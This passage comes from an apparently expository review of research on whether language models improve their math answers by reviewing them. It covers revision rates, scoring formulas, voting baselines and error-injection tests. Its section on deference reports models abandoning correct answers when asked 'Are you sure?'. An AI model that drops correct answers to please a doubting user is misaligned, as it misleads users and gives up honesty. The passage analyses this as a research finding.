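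Yang and colleagues' GSM8K results show how the formula works, although the models date from 2024 and newer ones have long overtaken them. Llama3-8B had a CL of 91.7% and a CS of 44.9%, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%:

0.710 × 0.917 + 0.290 × 0.449 = 0.781.

GPT-4 Turbo had a CL of 96.8% and a CS of 23.9%, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%:

0.936 × 0.968 + 0.064 × 0.239 = 0.921.

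At these rates, on 1,000 problems Llama3-8B would change about 59 right answers to wrong ones and correct about 130 wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo would change about 30 right answers to wrong ones, but it would start with 64 wrong answers and correct about 15 of them. With the same CL and CS on a harder set where it started at 71.0%, its accuracy would rise to 75.7%.

Reitich expresses this as a break-even condition. Review raises accuracy only if

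CS > (1 − CL) · Acc₁ / (1 − Acc₁).

The multiplier Acc₁ / (1 − Acc₁) is 3 for a model that starts at 75% and 19 for one that starts at 95%. GPT-4 Turbo would have needed a CS of about 47% to break even. A model that starts at 95% ends up worse if it changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones, even if it corrects every error. A strong model may well start that high on school radical equations.

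High starting accuracy also makes CS hard to measure, because there are few errors to repair. Yang and colleagues sampled three answers from GPT-4 Turbo to each of 500 GSM8K problems. The model's CS is calculated from only the wrong answers, about 96 of the 1,500, and some of them are repeated attempts at the same problem.

### How prompts trade one rate for the other

Yang and colleagues also tested whether wording could improve both rates at once. They used three prompts to ask Llama3-8B to review its answers. The first just repeated the question, the second suggested that the answer was probably correct, and the third began "Are you sure?". The table gives percentages. The accuracies for the second and third prompts were calculated with the formula above, assuming the same starting accuracy, 71.0% on GSM8K and 62.3% on BoolQ.

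| Prompt | GSM8K: CL | CS | Accuracy after | BoolQ: CL | CS | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 91.7 | 44.9 | 78.1 | 86.0 | 29.8 | 64.8 |
| "Likely to be correct" | 93.5 | 32.9 | 75.9 | 96.1 | 8.9 | 63.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 77.7 | 47.9 | 69.1 | 54.6 | 62.3 | 57.5 |

Reassuring prompts raised CL and lowered CS, while prompts expressing doubt did the opposite. On GSM8K, asking "Are you sure?" raised CS by three points and lowered CL by 14. CL also rose and CS fell as more of the worked examples in the prompt showed a model keeping a right answer.

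We would expect this if the wording mainly changed how willing the model was to switch answers, without making it better at spotting wrong ones. Zhang found a similar pattern when 11 models reviewed the same first answers to BoolQ under five different instructions. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful instructions to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

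On yes/no questions, switching a wrong answer always corrects it, so a useless reviewer can get an almost perfect CS. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one model only on examples in which the first answer was wrong. On BoolQ, it reversed nearly every answer, giving a CS of 98.9% and a CL of 1.3%, and its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. The "keep only the largest candidate" shortcut has the same weakness on equations, since it would correct {3, −2} but ruin {1, 2}.

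### A single score and its limits

To compare models on one scale, Yang and colleagues propose the Relative Self-correction Score (RSS):

RSS = (Acc₂ − Acc₁²) / (2Acc₁ − 2Acc₁²).

The score shows where Acc₂ falls between a lower and an upper bound. Both bounds assume that CS ≤ Acc₁ ≤ CL, meaning that a model should do no better than its average on questions it has just got wrong, and no worse than its average on questions it has just got right. In the worst case, CS = 0 and CL = Acc₁, so Acc₂ = Acc₁². In the best case, CS = Acc₁ and CL = 1, so Acc₂ = 2Acc₁ − Acc₁². A model whose accuracy doesn't change scores 0.5. On GSM8K, Llama3-8B scored 0.673 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.381.

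Rearranging the formula gives

RSS = 1/2 + (Acc₂ − Acc₁) / (2Acc₁(1 − Acc₁)),

so the score is the net change in accuracy on a different scale, and it hides the four outcomes just as the net change does. It also doesn't fully remove the influence of starting accuracy, which was its purpose. GPT-4 Turbo's CL and CS would earn it 0.61 if it started at 71.0%, compared with 0.38 at its actual 93.6%.

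The assumption fails for the kind of mistake that extraneous solutions involve. For example, a model that does not at first substitute its candidates into the original equation gets 20% right on a test where only one equation in five has no extraneous candidate. If it substitutes every candidate on review, keeps all its right answers and corrects all the others, Acc₂ is 1. Its score is then (1 − 0.04) / (0.40 − 0.08) = 3.0, on a scale meant to run from 0 to 1. The assumption would have capped its CS at 20%, which makes sense if the model got the other questions wrong because they were hard, but here it only left out an easy step.

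Measured results can also break the assumption. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K with a CS of 35.0%, which gives a score of about 1.39. Yang and colleagues' results for GPT-4 Turbo on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, include a CL of 81.7%, below the starting accuracy of 85.0%, although they state that their experiments support the inequality.

### What answering again would achieve

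Suppose that a model doesn't look at its first answer at all when asked to review it and simply solves the problem again. Let the test contain 100 easy questions, which it solves with probability 0.9, and 100 hard ones, which it solves with probability 0.3. On average, this happens:

| | Right at first | Right both times | Wrong at first | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
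| Hard questions | 30 | 9 | 70 | 21 |
| All | 120 | 90 | 80 | 30 |

CL is 90/120 = 0.75 and CS is 30/80 = 0.375, while accuracy stays at 0.60. The model corrected more than a third of its errors without examining any of them, so a positive CS alone doesn't show that a model diagnosed an error. A model that substitutes its candidates into the original equation in half of its attempts will also turn {3, −2} into {3} half the time just by starting over.

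A fair control is to have the model answer each question twice, without showing it the first answer, and calculate CL and CS from those pairs. If CL and CS are both higher with review than in the control, review has added something that another attempt would not.

Independent attempts always satisfy CS ≤ Acc₁ ≤ CL, because the questions a model gets right tend to be the ones it finds easier. Repetition alone therefore produces the inequality behind the RSS. A CS above Acc₁ would be better evidence of real checking, since repetition under the same conditions can't produce it on average, but the RSS's bounds rule it out.

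The conditions have to be the same, however. Llama-3.1-8B's CS of 35.0% in Zhang's tests is twice its starting accuracy, but that starting accuracy is suspiciously low, since the older Llama3-8B got 71.0% on the same benchmark in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The first prompt or the way the answers were read may have lowered the newer model's first score. If so, some of its "repairs" were answers it could have given the first time.

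### Comparison at equal cost

Review also uses extra computation, which can usually improve accuracy in simpler ways. Three rounds of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, take seven calls to the model. Mirzaei (2026) argues in *Sample More, Reflect Less* that the fair comparison is to generate independent solutions using the same total computation and have a program pick the most common answer.

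Mirzaei counted all the tokens (words and word fragments) the model generated, including those in critiques and discarded drafts. The model wrote 16 independent solutions to each question. Mirzaei drew groups of different sizes from these solutions to get a curve of voting accuracy against token count, which gave the accuracy of voting at the exact number of tokens each review method used.

On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, Qwen2.5-7B reached 66.7% with one ordinary solution of 543 tokens on average. With Self-Refine, it also reached 66.7% but used 2,627 tokens. Voting with that many tokens reached 73.0%. Self-Refine therefore scored 6.3 points lower than voting did with the same number of tokens, a gap that would be missed by comparing Self-Refine only with the single solution.

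Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons, covering Self-Refine and several other methods. No method was reliably better than voting in any of them. Methods were reliably worse in ten, but only two of those results remain significant after correcting for all 36 tests. Each benchmark supplied 150 questions, so the typical comparison could not detect differences smaller than about five or six points. The models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much stronger ones.

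One experiment compared two ways of choosing an answer that use nearly the same amount of compute. The model wrote eight solutions and then picked one as the best, while a program picked the most common answer among the same eight. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B's choice was right 52.0% of the time, and the most common answer was right 69.3% of the time. For the 7B model, the figures were 71.3% and 72.7%, too close to show which method is better.

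Voting is a weaker alternative to revision when wrong attempts agree with each other, as they tend to when a model skips a check. In the *DeepLook* example, the most common answer in 512 attempts was the extraneous 31/9. If all the wrong attempts at each question in the 200-question test above gave the same answer, a vote among seven attempts would solve 99.7% of the easy questions but only 12.6% of the hard ones, and overall accuracy would fall from 60% to about 56%. One review that made the model substitute its candidate answers into the original equation could do better with much less computation. The two approaches can also be combined. According to *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026), Snell and colleagues divided computation between revising and resampling based on how hard each problem was likely to be.

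Systems that review only selected answers should be compared with two baselines, one that keeps every first answer and one that accepts every revision. Zhang trained a selector to choose which answers to review, using features of the first response. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the selector raised accuracy from 17.4% to 43.6%, but accepting every revision gave 43.0%, so the selector added only 0.6 points. On BoolQ, accepting every revision lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the selector raised it to 86.0%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it isn't clear from the records that every selector was tested on fresh questions.

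### Many rounds of review

If a model reviews its answer repeatedly and CL and CS stay the same, the formula for one round applies again and again. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, write the accuracy after round t as

Accₜ = Accₜ₋₁ · CL + (1 − Accₜ₋₁) · CS = (CL − CS) · Accₜ₋₁ + CS.

Accuracy stops changing when the number of repaired answers equals the number of lost ones. Setting Accₜ and Accₜ₋₁ to the same value L gives

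L = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

Each round multiplies the distance from L by CL − CS, so Accₜ = L − (CL − CS)ᵗ · (L − Acc₀), where Acc₀ is the accuracy before any review. With the GSM8K rates above, Llama3-8B would rise from 71.0% towards 84.4%, and GPT-4 Turbo would fall from 93.6% towards 88.2%. L is a limit that accuracy can approach from above or below, although Yang and colleagues call it an upper bound. With the "Are you sure?" prompt, Llama3-8B's limit is 68.2%, below its starting accuracy. When Yang and colleagues tried such a prompt over several rounds, the model's accuracy declined.

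The assumption of constant rates can fail even in a simple hypothetical case. Suppose a model gets 60% of a test right, gets 20% wrong because it skips a substitution check, and gets the remaining 20% wrong because the questions are too hard. Each review fixes half of the remaining errors from skipped checks, never helps with the hard questions and never makes a right answer wrong. The table compares the true accuracy with a prediction based on the CL and CS of the first round (all figures are percentages).

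| Round | True accuracy | CS in that round | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | – | 60.0 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 25.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 75.0 | 16.7 | 77.5 |
| 3 | 77.5 | 10.0 | 83.1 |
| Limit | 80.0 | 0 | 100 |

CS falls because the first rounds fix the errors that are easier to repair, so the questions still wrong in later rounds are harder to repair on average. The chance of repairing any given question stays the same. Yang and colleagues derive their formula for a single question and assume it also holds for a whole dataset.

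Their evidence for the assumption is reasonable but limited. CL and CS stayed nearly constant for Llama3-8B, the only model for which they report this check. Predictions from one round closely matched accuracy over five rounds in a selection from eight models and eight datasets. They also started Llama3-8B at accuracies from 0% to 100% by supplying its first answers, and it always ended up at about the same level. This result doesn't test whether the rates for the whole dataset are constant, because if each question has its own fixed rates, the influence of the first answer normally fades even when the overall CL and CS drift.

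Reitich tested how well such rates carry over to a different mix of questions, using arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. One model solved each problem, then solved it again after being shown another model's solution. Rates pooled over all levels predicted accuracy on the second attempt with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix stayed the same. When the test contained only one level, the average error grew to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. This wasn't self-review, but accuracy after self-review is calculated from the rates in the same way. A CL and CS measured on GSM8K may therefore be poor predictors of revised accuracy on a set of radical equations.

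### Why detection needs correct solutions

CL and CS compare two answers. A model that only gives a verdict on a solution produces no second answer to score, so Reitich treats verdicts as a separate kind of measurement. Scoring verdicts requires a detection rate, the share of wrong solutions the model flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of correct solutions it flags. A tester can measure the false-alarm rate only by including correct solutions.

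The detection rate and the false-alarm rate mean little without each other. Li's detection rate of 81.5% for GPT-3.5 would be impressive with a false-alarm rate of 5% but worthless with one of 80%. Mirzaei ran Reflexion, which asks a model whether its answer is correct and retries only if the model says no. Qwen2.5-1.5B approved every answer it gave, so it raised no false alarms but also detected none of its errors, which made up 26% of its answers on GSM8K and 54% on MATH-500.

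The value of a flag also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a model flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so about 70% of its flags are mistaken. The same model would look far more reliable on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers than it would be in use.

The correct solutions in the test should resemble the flawed ones. If every correct solution had a single value, a model that flags any answer with two values would never raise a false alarm. The test therefore also needs correct solutions with two values, such as {1, 2} for √(3x − 2) = x.

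A model can raise a false alarm and still keep a right answer. For example, it may doubt that 3 is a solution, substitute it again and keep it. This counts as a false alarm in its verdict but as a right answer kept in CL. To measure both, a tester has to record the verdict and the revised answer separately.

### Scoring localisation and repair

A localisation test also needs solutions without errors, as in *ProcessBench*. Otherwise, a model that always names some step would not be penalised for inventing errors. The number of steps matters too, because a random guess finds the error one time in three in a three-step solution and one time in 20 in a 20-step solution.

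A tester can measure localisation over all flawed solutions or only over those that the model flagged. The second figure will often be higher, because errors that are easy to notice may also be easy to find. Testers should state which measure they used, and they should use the same one for both sides when comparing a model's own errors with the same errors in someone else's work, as in the blind-spot ratio discussed later.

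Measuring repair raises a similar problem. If a tester uses only the errors that each model found unaided, a model that finds only obvious mistakes gets an easier test. The tester can instead tell every model where the error is and ask for a correction. Tyen and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that models could often correct an error once told its location, even though they were poor at finding it. Zhang cites their work as evidence that finding mistakes is a separate bottleneck.

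When the error is an extraneous solution, telling the model where it is almost tells it the repair, because the model only has to delete a value. The misfactored version of the running example, with candidates 2 and −3, would be a harder test of repair, because the model would have to redo the factoring to recover 3.

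## Does asking a model to review its answer make it more accurate?

In experiments on mathematics, asking a model to review its answer has sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Much of the difference in results comes from the information the model received between its first and second answers. Some procedures revealed that the first answer was wrong, and others added instructions missing from the first prompt.

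### Early gains, mostly outside mathematics

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early argument for having models review their answers. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the paper reported an average improvement of about 20 points.

Mathematics was the exception. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed at 64.1%, while ChatGPT's rose from 74.8% to 75.0% and GPT-4's from 92.9% to 93.1%. Each 0.2-point gain is about three of the 1,319 problems. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions. Since a quarter of all its solutions were wrong, it flagged at most a quarter of its errors. The gains grew to more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

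The largest gains came from writing tasks, where the scores often measured preference. In the dialogue task, for example, GPT-4's revised reply won 74.6% of comparisons and its original reply won 25.4%. Madaan and colleagues report the 49.2-point gap as the improvement, but it does not measure a rise in accuracy. A reply can nearly always be made more engaging, whereas a correct answer, such as {3} for √(x + 6) = x, cannot be made more correct.

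### How the answer key raised the scores

Other studies had reported larger gains on reasoning tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the gains of two methods, RCI and Reflexion, to their use of the answer key.

The model gives a first answer, and a program compares it with the answer key. If they match, the answer counts as correct and the exchange ends. If they don't, the model is asked to find problems and answer again, and the program checks the new answer the same way. Because the model is never asked to review a right answer, it has no chance to change one to a wrong answer. This fixes the Confidence Level at 100%, so accuracy cannot fall.

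Huang and colleagues reproduced this procedure with up to two rounds of review, then removed the key so that the model itself had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Review with the key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
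| | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Guessing could have produced some of the gains made with the answer key. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a guesser who knows that the first choice was wrong and has two more tries will find the right one half the time. Guessing would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached through review. It would have raised GPT-4 from 82.0% to 91.0%, well above the 85.5% it reached through review.

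Equations with one extraneous candidate are even easier to solve this way, since a model told that {3, −2} is wrong only has to drop one value. If it drops the wrong one, it can switch to the other in the second round.

Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Even when a model corrects its answer, it can misidentify the error. In one problem, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of them won't come. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent quarter and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. On review it gave the correct answer, $24, but it said its mistake was using 0.75 bags per guest, a figure given in the problem.

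The smaller losses could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 answered the full GSM8K and CommonsenseQA test sets, but the other models answered samples of 200 questions. GPT-4 Turbo's fall on GSM8K from 91.5% to 90.0% after two reviews is a difference of three questions. Llama-2's fall from 62.0% to 36.5% is far too large to be chance. The experiments therefore give good evidence that review didn't help these models, but weaker evidence that it generally lowers accuracy. Yang and colleagues later found that Llama3-8B gained seven points on GSM8K without an answer key, which also counts against a general rule.

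When Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers, the copies reached 83.0% on GSM8K after nine responses in total. A vote among nine independent responses scored higher, at 88.2%.

### Instructions that appear only in the review

A review can also look useful because it gives the model information that the first prompt should have included. One of the *Self-Refine* tasks was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts rose from 44% to 67% after review. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt didn't clearly require all the concepts, whereas the feedback pointed out missing ones.

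When the first prompt included an instruction to use every concept, the model covered 81.8% of them on its first attempt, and reviewing lowered this to 75.1%. An experiment on radical equations could make the same mistake if only the review prompt mentions substituting candidates into the original equation. Any gain might then come from the reminder, and the same sentence in the first prompt might have produced it with less computation.

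### Finding the error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tried to identify which part of self-correction fails. They collected logical mistakes that language models had made and asked several leading models of the time to find them. The models generally struggled, even when the mistake was objective and unambiguous. When the researchers supplied the true location of the mistake and had the model go back to that point and continue, performance rose on all five reasoning tasks.

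Tyen and colleagues conclude that models struggle to find mistakes but can correct those they are told about. However, telling a model where its mistake is also reveals that there is one, which, as with the answer key, protects right answers from unnecessary changes. The result shows that the models could repair errors under favourable conditions, but not how many right answers they would spoil if they had to search for errors themselves. In Li's experiment, hints that the models wrote for themselves lowered the repair rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which suggests that the source of information about an error's location matters a great deal.

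Models may fail to find the wrong step in a solution even when they have a correct one to compare it with. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gave models a student's wrong solution and the reference solution, and they still had trouble locating the error.

In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier study in which prompting a model for its own feedback led to successful self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on some tasks unusually well suited to it.

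Radical equations are plausibly among the tasks well suited to self-correction. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer doesn't give the right answer in the first place. When a model gives an extraneous solution, it may have skipped checking by substitution, a separate step that is much easier than solving the equation. A request for review could prompt the model to do that check. Their experiments, however, used word problems and general-knowledge questions, where a review often means redoing the original work.

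### A larger comparison of methods

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reporting that self-correction improves accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, compares self-correction methods across seven datasets and a range of models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

RCI prompts the model to find problems with its answer and then improve it, using the same wording as Huang and colleagues used with GPT-3.5. In chain-of-verification (CoVe), the model writes questions that would test its answer, answers them separately and then revises. The table gives average accuracy in percent. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

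| Method | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 86.5 | 75.1 | 18.6 |
| Step-by-step prompt, no review | 92.0 | 72.6 | 16.5 |
| RCI | 87.0 | 74.9 | 20.0 |
| CoVe | 92.2 | 79.3 | 37.4 |
| Self-Refine | 91.7 | 81.8 | 40.7 |
| Reflexion without search tools | 67.6 | 65.0 | 19.3 |

RCI, the simplest request for review, barely changed accuracy in mathematics. CoVe and Self-Refine gained more than five points on GSM8K, but so did a step-by-step prompt with no review. Their gains on MATH are better evidence that review helps, since the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy there. But the Self-Refine prompt includes nine worked examples written as Python programs, while the baseline prompt only explains how to format the answer, so comparing them can't separate the effect of reviewing from the effect of the examples.

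The GPQA results are the least trustworthy, although they look the most impressive. GPQA normally offers four options, so random guessing would score 25%, yet the average baseline is 18.6% and Qwen2.5-7B's is 7.5%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the grader couldn't parse many of the first answers, or that the models didn't answer in the required form. A second response that only fixed the format would then count as a correction.

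The study by Tie and colleagues also has small samples and inconsistent results. They say they drew about 100 questions from each dataset, and they report no error bars for the main results. In those results, Reflexion without search tools scores ten points below the baseline on MATH, but in a separate cost comparison on 150 problems, it scores four points above the baseline.

The printed examples raise further doubts. One asks for the sum of the solutions of x² − 5x + 5 = 9. The model correctly answers 5, but the answer key lists 3, so a review that changed the answer to 3 would earn credit. In a Self-Refine example, the question asks for the degree of a polynomial, but the model reviews a program about cars in a parking lot. The Reflexion prompts state that the model's previous attempt failed, and in the printed run the system reports that the final answer is correct, so information from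 the answer key seems to have leaked to the model again. Reflexion without tools still did badly. The system rejected two of the model's three actions in that run as invalid, so formatting may have been part of the reason.

Tie and colleagues measured repairs and losses separately for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With CoVe on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the model repaired 36.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.0% of its right ones. They regard figures like these as evidence of effective correction with little misjudgement. But Claude's baseline accuracy on AQuA was 81.3%, and at that level the repairs and losses almost cancel out:

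0.813 × 0.920 + 0.187 × 0.360 = 0.815.

Claude's initial accuracy on GPQA was 32.3%, and similar rates would raise it to about 51%. This assumes that the rates apply to the whole of each dataset.

CoVe resembles a substitution check more closely than the other methods do. A question such as "Does x = −2 satisfy √(x + 6) = x?" contains everything the model needs to answer it, but the model has to write such questions itself. In a printed example about buying a cake, the model writes a verification question about whether the cake costs 6 euros. It doesn't see the original problem when it answers, so it replies that it can't verify the price.

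### Do stronger models make errors that are harder to correct?

In the three-model experiment described earlier, Li found that the most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94.0% of 500 longer GSM8K problems and repaired five of its 30 errors. GPT-3.5 solved 66.4% and repaired 45 of 168, while Claude 3 Haiku solved 70.4% and repaired 43 of 148. Li's explanation, the Error Depth Hypothesis, is that strong models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so their remaining errors tend to come from misunderstanding the problem or setting it up wrongly, which rereading the solution is less likely to fix.

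The difference in repair rates could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. If DeepSeek's true rate were 28%, the other two models' combined rate, it would repair five or fewer of 30 errors about one time in eight. However, Yang and colleagues' results point in the same direction, since GPT-4 Turbo had a lower Critique Score than Llama3-8B on GSM8K.

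The evidence for the explanation is weaker. Li reports that calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. However, the models classified their own errors, which the experiment had already shown they were unreliable at recognising. DeepSeek's percentages also can't describe all 30 of its errors. Li reports that in 44% of them the model misunderstood the problem or set it up wrongly, but no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%.

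A simpler account is that a strong model gets most questions right every time and a few wrong almost every time. Such a model would repair few errors even if it ignored its first answer and solved the problem again. Giving the models fresh attempts at the same questions would show whether the type of error matters beyond this consistency.

Li also let the models verify and solve again for up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 repaired 67.9% of its errors and Claude repaired 60.8%, which Li presents as compensation for weak detection. But three independent tries at their one-round rates would repair about 61% and 64%. DeepSeek repaired only 20%, compared with an expected 42%, so its errors seem to have been more persistent. All these figures cover only answers that were wrong to begin with, so they don't show how many right answers the extra rounds would have spoiled.

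### Repeating the same failure

If a second attempt succeeds because the model diagnosed its mistake, that type of mistake should become less common among the attempts that still fail. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, tested this with eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The models had to write new questions for a psychological test called the Cognitive Reflection Test. A valid question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't copy an existing test question.

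In each of 64 sessions, the model being tested wrote four questions, and three language models judged them. The tested model then explained why the rejected questions had failed and wrote advice for itself. It tried again once with each of three forms of this advice, and once with only an instruction to replace the failed questions. The average share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%.

Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 484 (85.4%) failed in the same way as before. The pass rates imply that a little over a quarter of all second attempts succeeded, so repeated failures made up about 61% of the total. Because a few types of failure were very common, many repeats would be expected by chance. If the type of each second failure had been picked at random from the same mix, about 74.7% would have matched the original failure. The observed rate was only about 11 points higher.

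The rise in valid questions is weak evidence of self-correction, because the models retried only the questions that the judges had rejected. Valid questions could not become invalid, just as right answers cannot become wrong when an answer key decides when to stop. If each rejected question had another 23.0% chance of success, the share of valid questions would rise to 40.7%, not far below the observed 44.1%. The plain retry also did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Weatherhead and colleagues reasonably attribute most of the improvement to the second chance.

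The study also reports that reasoning models gained less than the others, 3.6 points compared with 11.1. But in its table of results for each model, the five reasoning models gained 21.6 points on average, and so did the other three. The safer reading is that the study found no advantage for reasoning models.

Writing test questions is very different from solving equations, because it has many acceptable answers and no quick check. The judges' verdicts also agreed only moderately with those of human graders. The high rate of repeated failures may not carry over to solving equations, where one substitution exposes the error.

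### Changing an answer out of deference

People usually ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake, so a model trained on human conversation may treat the question as evidence of one. When researchers ask it after every answer, the question is not evidence of a mistake, and a model that changes its answer in response will change correct answers as well as wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on the yes/no questions of BoolQ. Compared with a prompt that only repeated the question, "Are you sure?" added 31.4 percentage points to the rate at which the model changed right answers and 32.5 points to the rate for wrong ones. Because the two increases were nearly equal and the model started with more right answers than wrong ones, accuracy fell.

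A request can also imply an error without expressing doubt. Huang and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 with "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." They then told it to improve its answer based on the problems it had found, which didn't clearly allow for finding none. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, so the model must have lost at least nearly half of its right answers. Deference may not be the only cause, since Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this dataset often seem relevant to the question, which makes them easy to switch to.

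More neutral wording helped in some cases, but a prompt that sounds neutral to a person can still lead a model to abandon right answers. Llama-2, which scored 62.0% on GSM8K before any review, was tested with three review prompts. After one review, its accuracy fell to 43.5% with a prompt that said the answer might be right or wrong and asked for any serious problems. It fell to 58.0% with a prompt that asked the model to verify whether the answer was correct and explain. On CommonsenseQA, the first prompt did better, with 37.5% accuracy compared with 24.0% for the second.

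Newer models may abandon right answers less often when asked to review them. In CorrectBench, RCI used the same request to find problems and lowered average accuracy on CommonsenseQA by only 3.7 points. One printed response reads, "No, I do not see any problems with my answer." The two studies used different models and samples, so the comparison is only suggestive. None of these studies measures how often models released in 2026 abandon a right answer when a user expresses doubt. Zhang's 2026 comparison of five review instructions used open models, not the leading commercial systems.

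A tester could use the matched equations to measure deference by supplying {3} as the first answer to √(x + 6) = x in half of the trials and {3, −2} in the other half. The model would then receive either a neutral request to restate its final answer or the question "Are you sure?". If doubt made the model change {3} as often as {3, −2}, the changes would look like deference. If it changed only {3, −2}, the question would seem to have prompted a check. The tester should also include √(3x − 2) = x with the correct first answer {1, 2}, because a model that responds to doubt by dropping a value at random would correct {3, −2} half the time without checking.

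## Why do models miss errors in their own work that they catch elsewhere?

A model that leaves a mistake in its own solution may be unable to recognise the mistake, or it may be able to but never check. Researchers try to separate these explanations with error injection. They write a mistake themselves and place it either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. If a model corrects the mistake in the user's message but not in its own turn, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

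### One mistake in two places

A language model receives a conversation as a single text, with labels showing who wrote each part. A tester who controls that text can write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. For √(x + 6) = x, the tester could start the model's reply with "The solutions are 3 and −2", or put the same sentence after the question in the user's message.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran this comparison on 14 open models that don't write long reasoning traces. The benchmark has three datasets:

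- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 grade-school problems with solutions that GPT-4.1 rewrote to include one mistake.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with wrong solutions that language models had produced without any planting.

The table shows the average percentage of final answers that the 14 models got right. For the middle column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the model's turn.

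| Dataset | Mistake in the model's turn | The same, followed by "Wait" | Mistake in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9 | 95.7 | 91.0 |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3 | 79.6 | 88.1 |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0 | 50.4 | 62.0 |

Tsui summarises each comparison with a ratio, the Self-Correction Blind Spot:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | mistake in the model's turn) / P(correct | mistake in the user's message).

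For example, if a model gets 20% right with the mistake in its own turn and 80% with the mistake in the user's message, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75, or 75%. The average blind spot in Tsui's tests was 64.5%. Outside mathematics, four of the models had a similar average of 62.8% on logic puzzles and on tracking objects as they change places.

Results for individual models vary widely around the average. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the SCLI5 mistakes in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, corrected 99.7% of these trivial mistakes in the user's message but only 42.7% in its own turn. Many commercial systems don't let testers write the start of a reply, so this test works on few of them.

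### Reading the ratio

The ratio becomes unstable when both rates are small. Suppose a model gets four of 100 problems right when the mistake is in the user's message and two when it is in the model's own turn. Its blind spot is 0.50, but one more right answer in its own turn would lower this to 0.25, and one fewer would raise it to 0.75. If the model instead got 80 and 20 right, the same change would move the ratio by only about 0.01.

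Very different results can also produce the same ratio. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.1-8B got 2.0% right with the mistake in its own turn and 18.1% with the mistake in the user's message, a blind spot of 0.89. A model with rates of 10% and 90% would have the same blind spot, although it could correct most mistakes in the user's message and Llama could correct few in either place. Tsui sets the ratio to 0 if a model never reaches the right answer when the mistake is in the user's message, so a model that can't correct anything appears to have no blind spot. Reports of the ratio should therefore include both rates.

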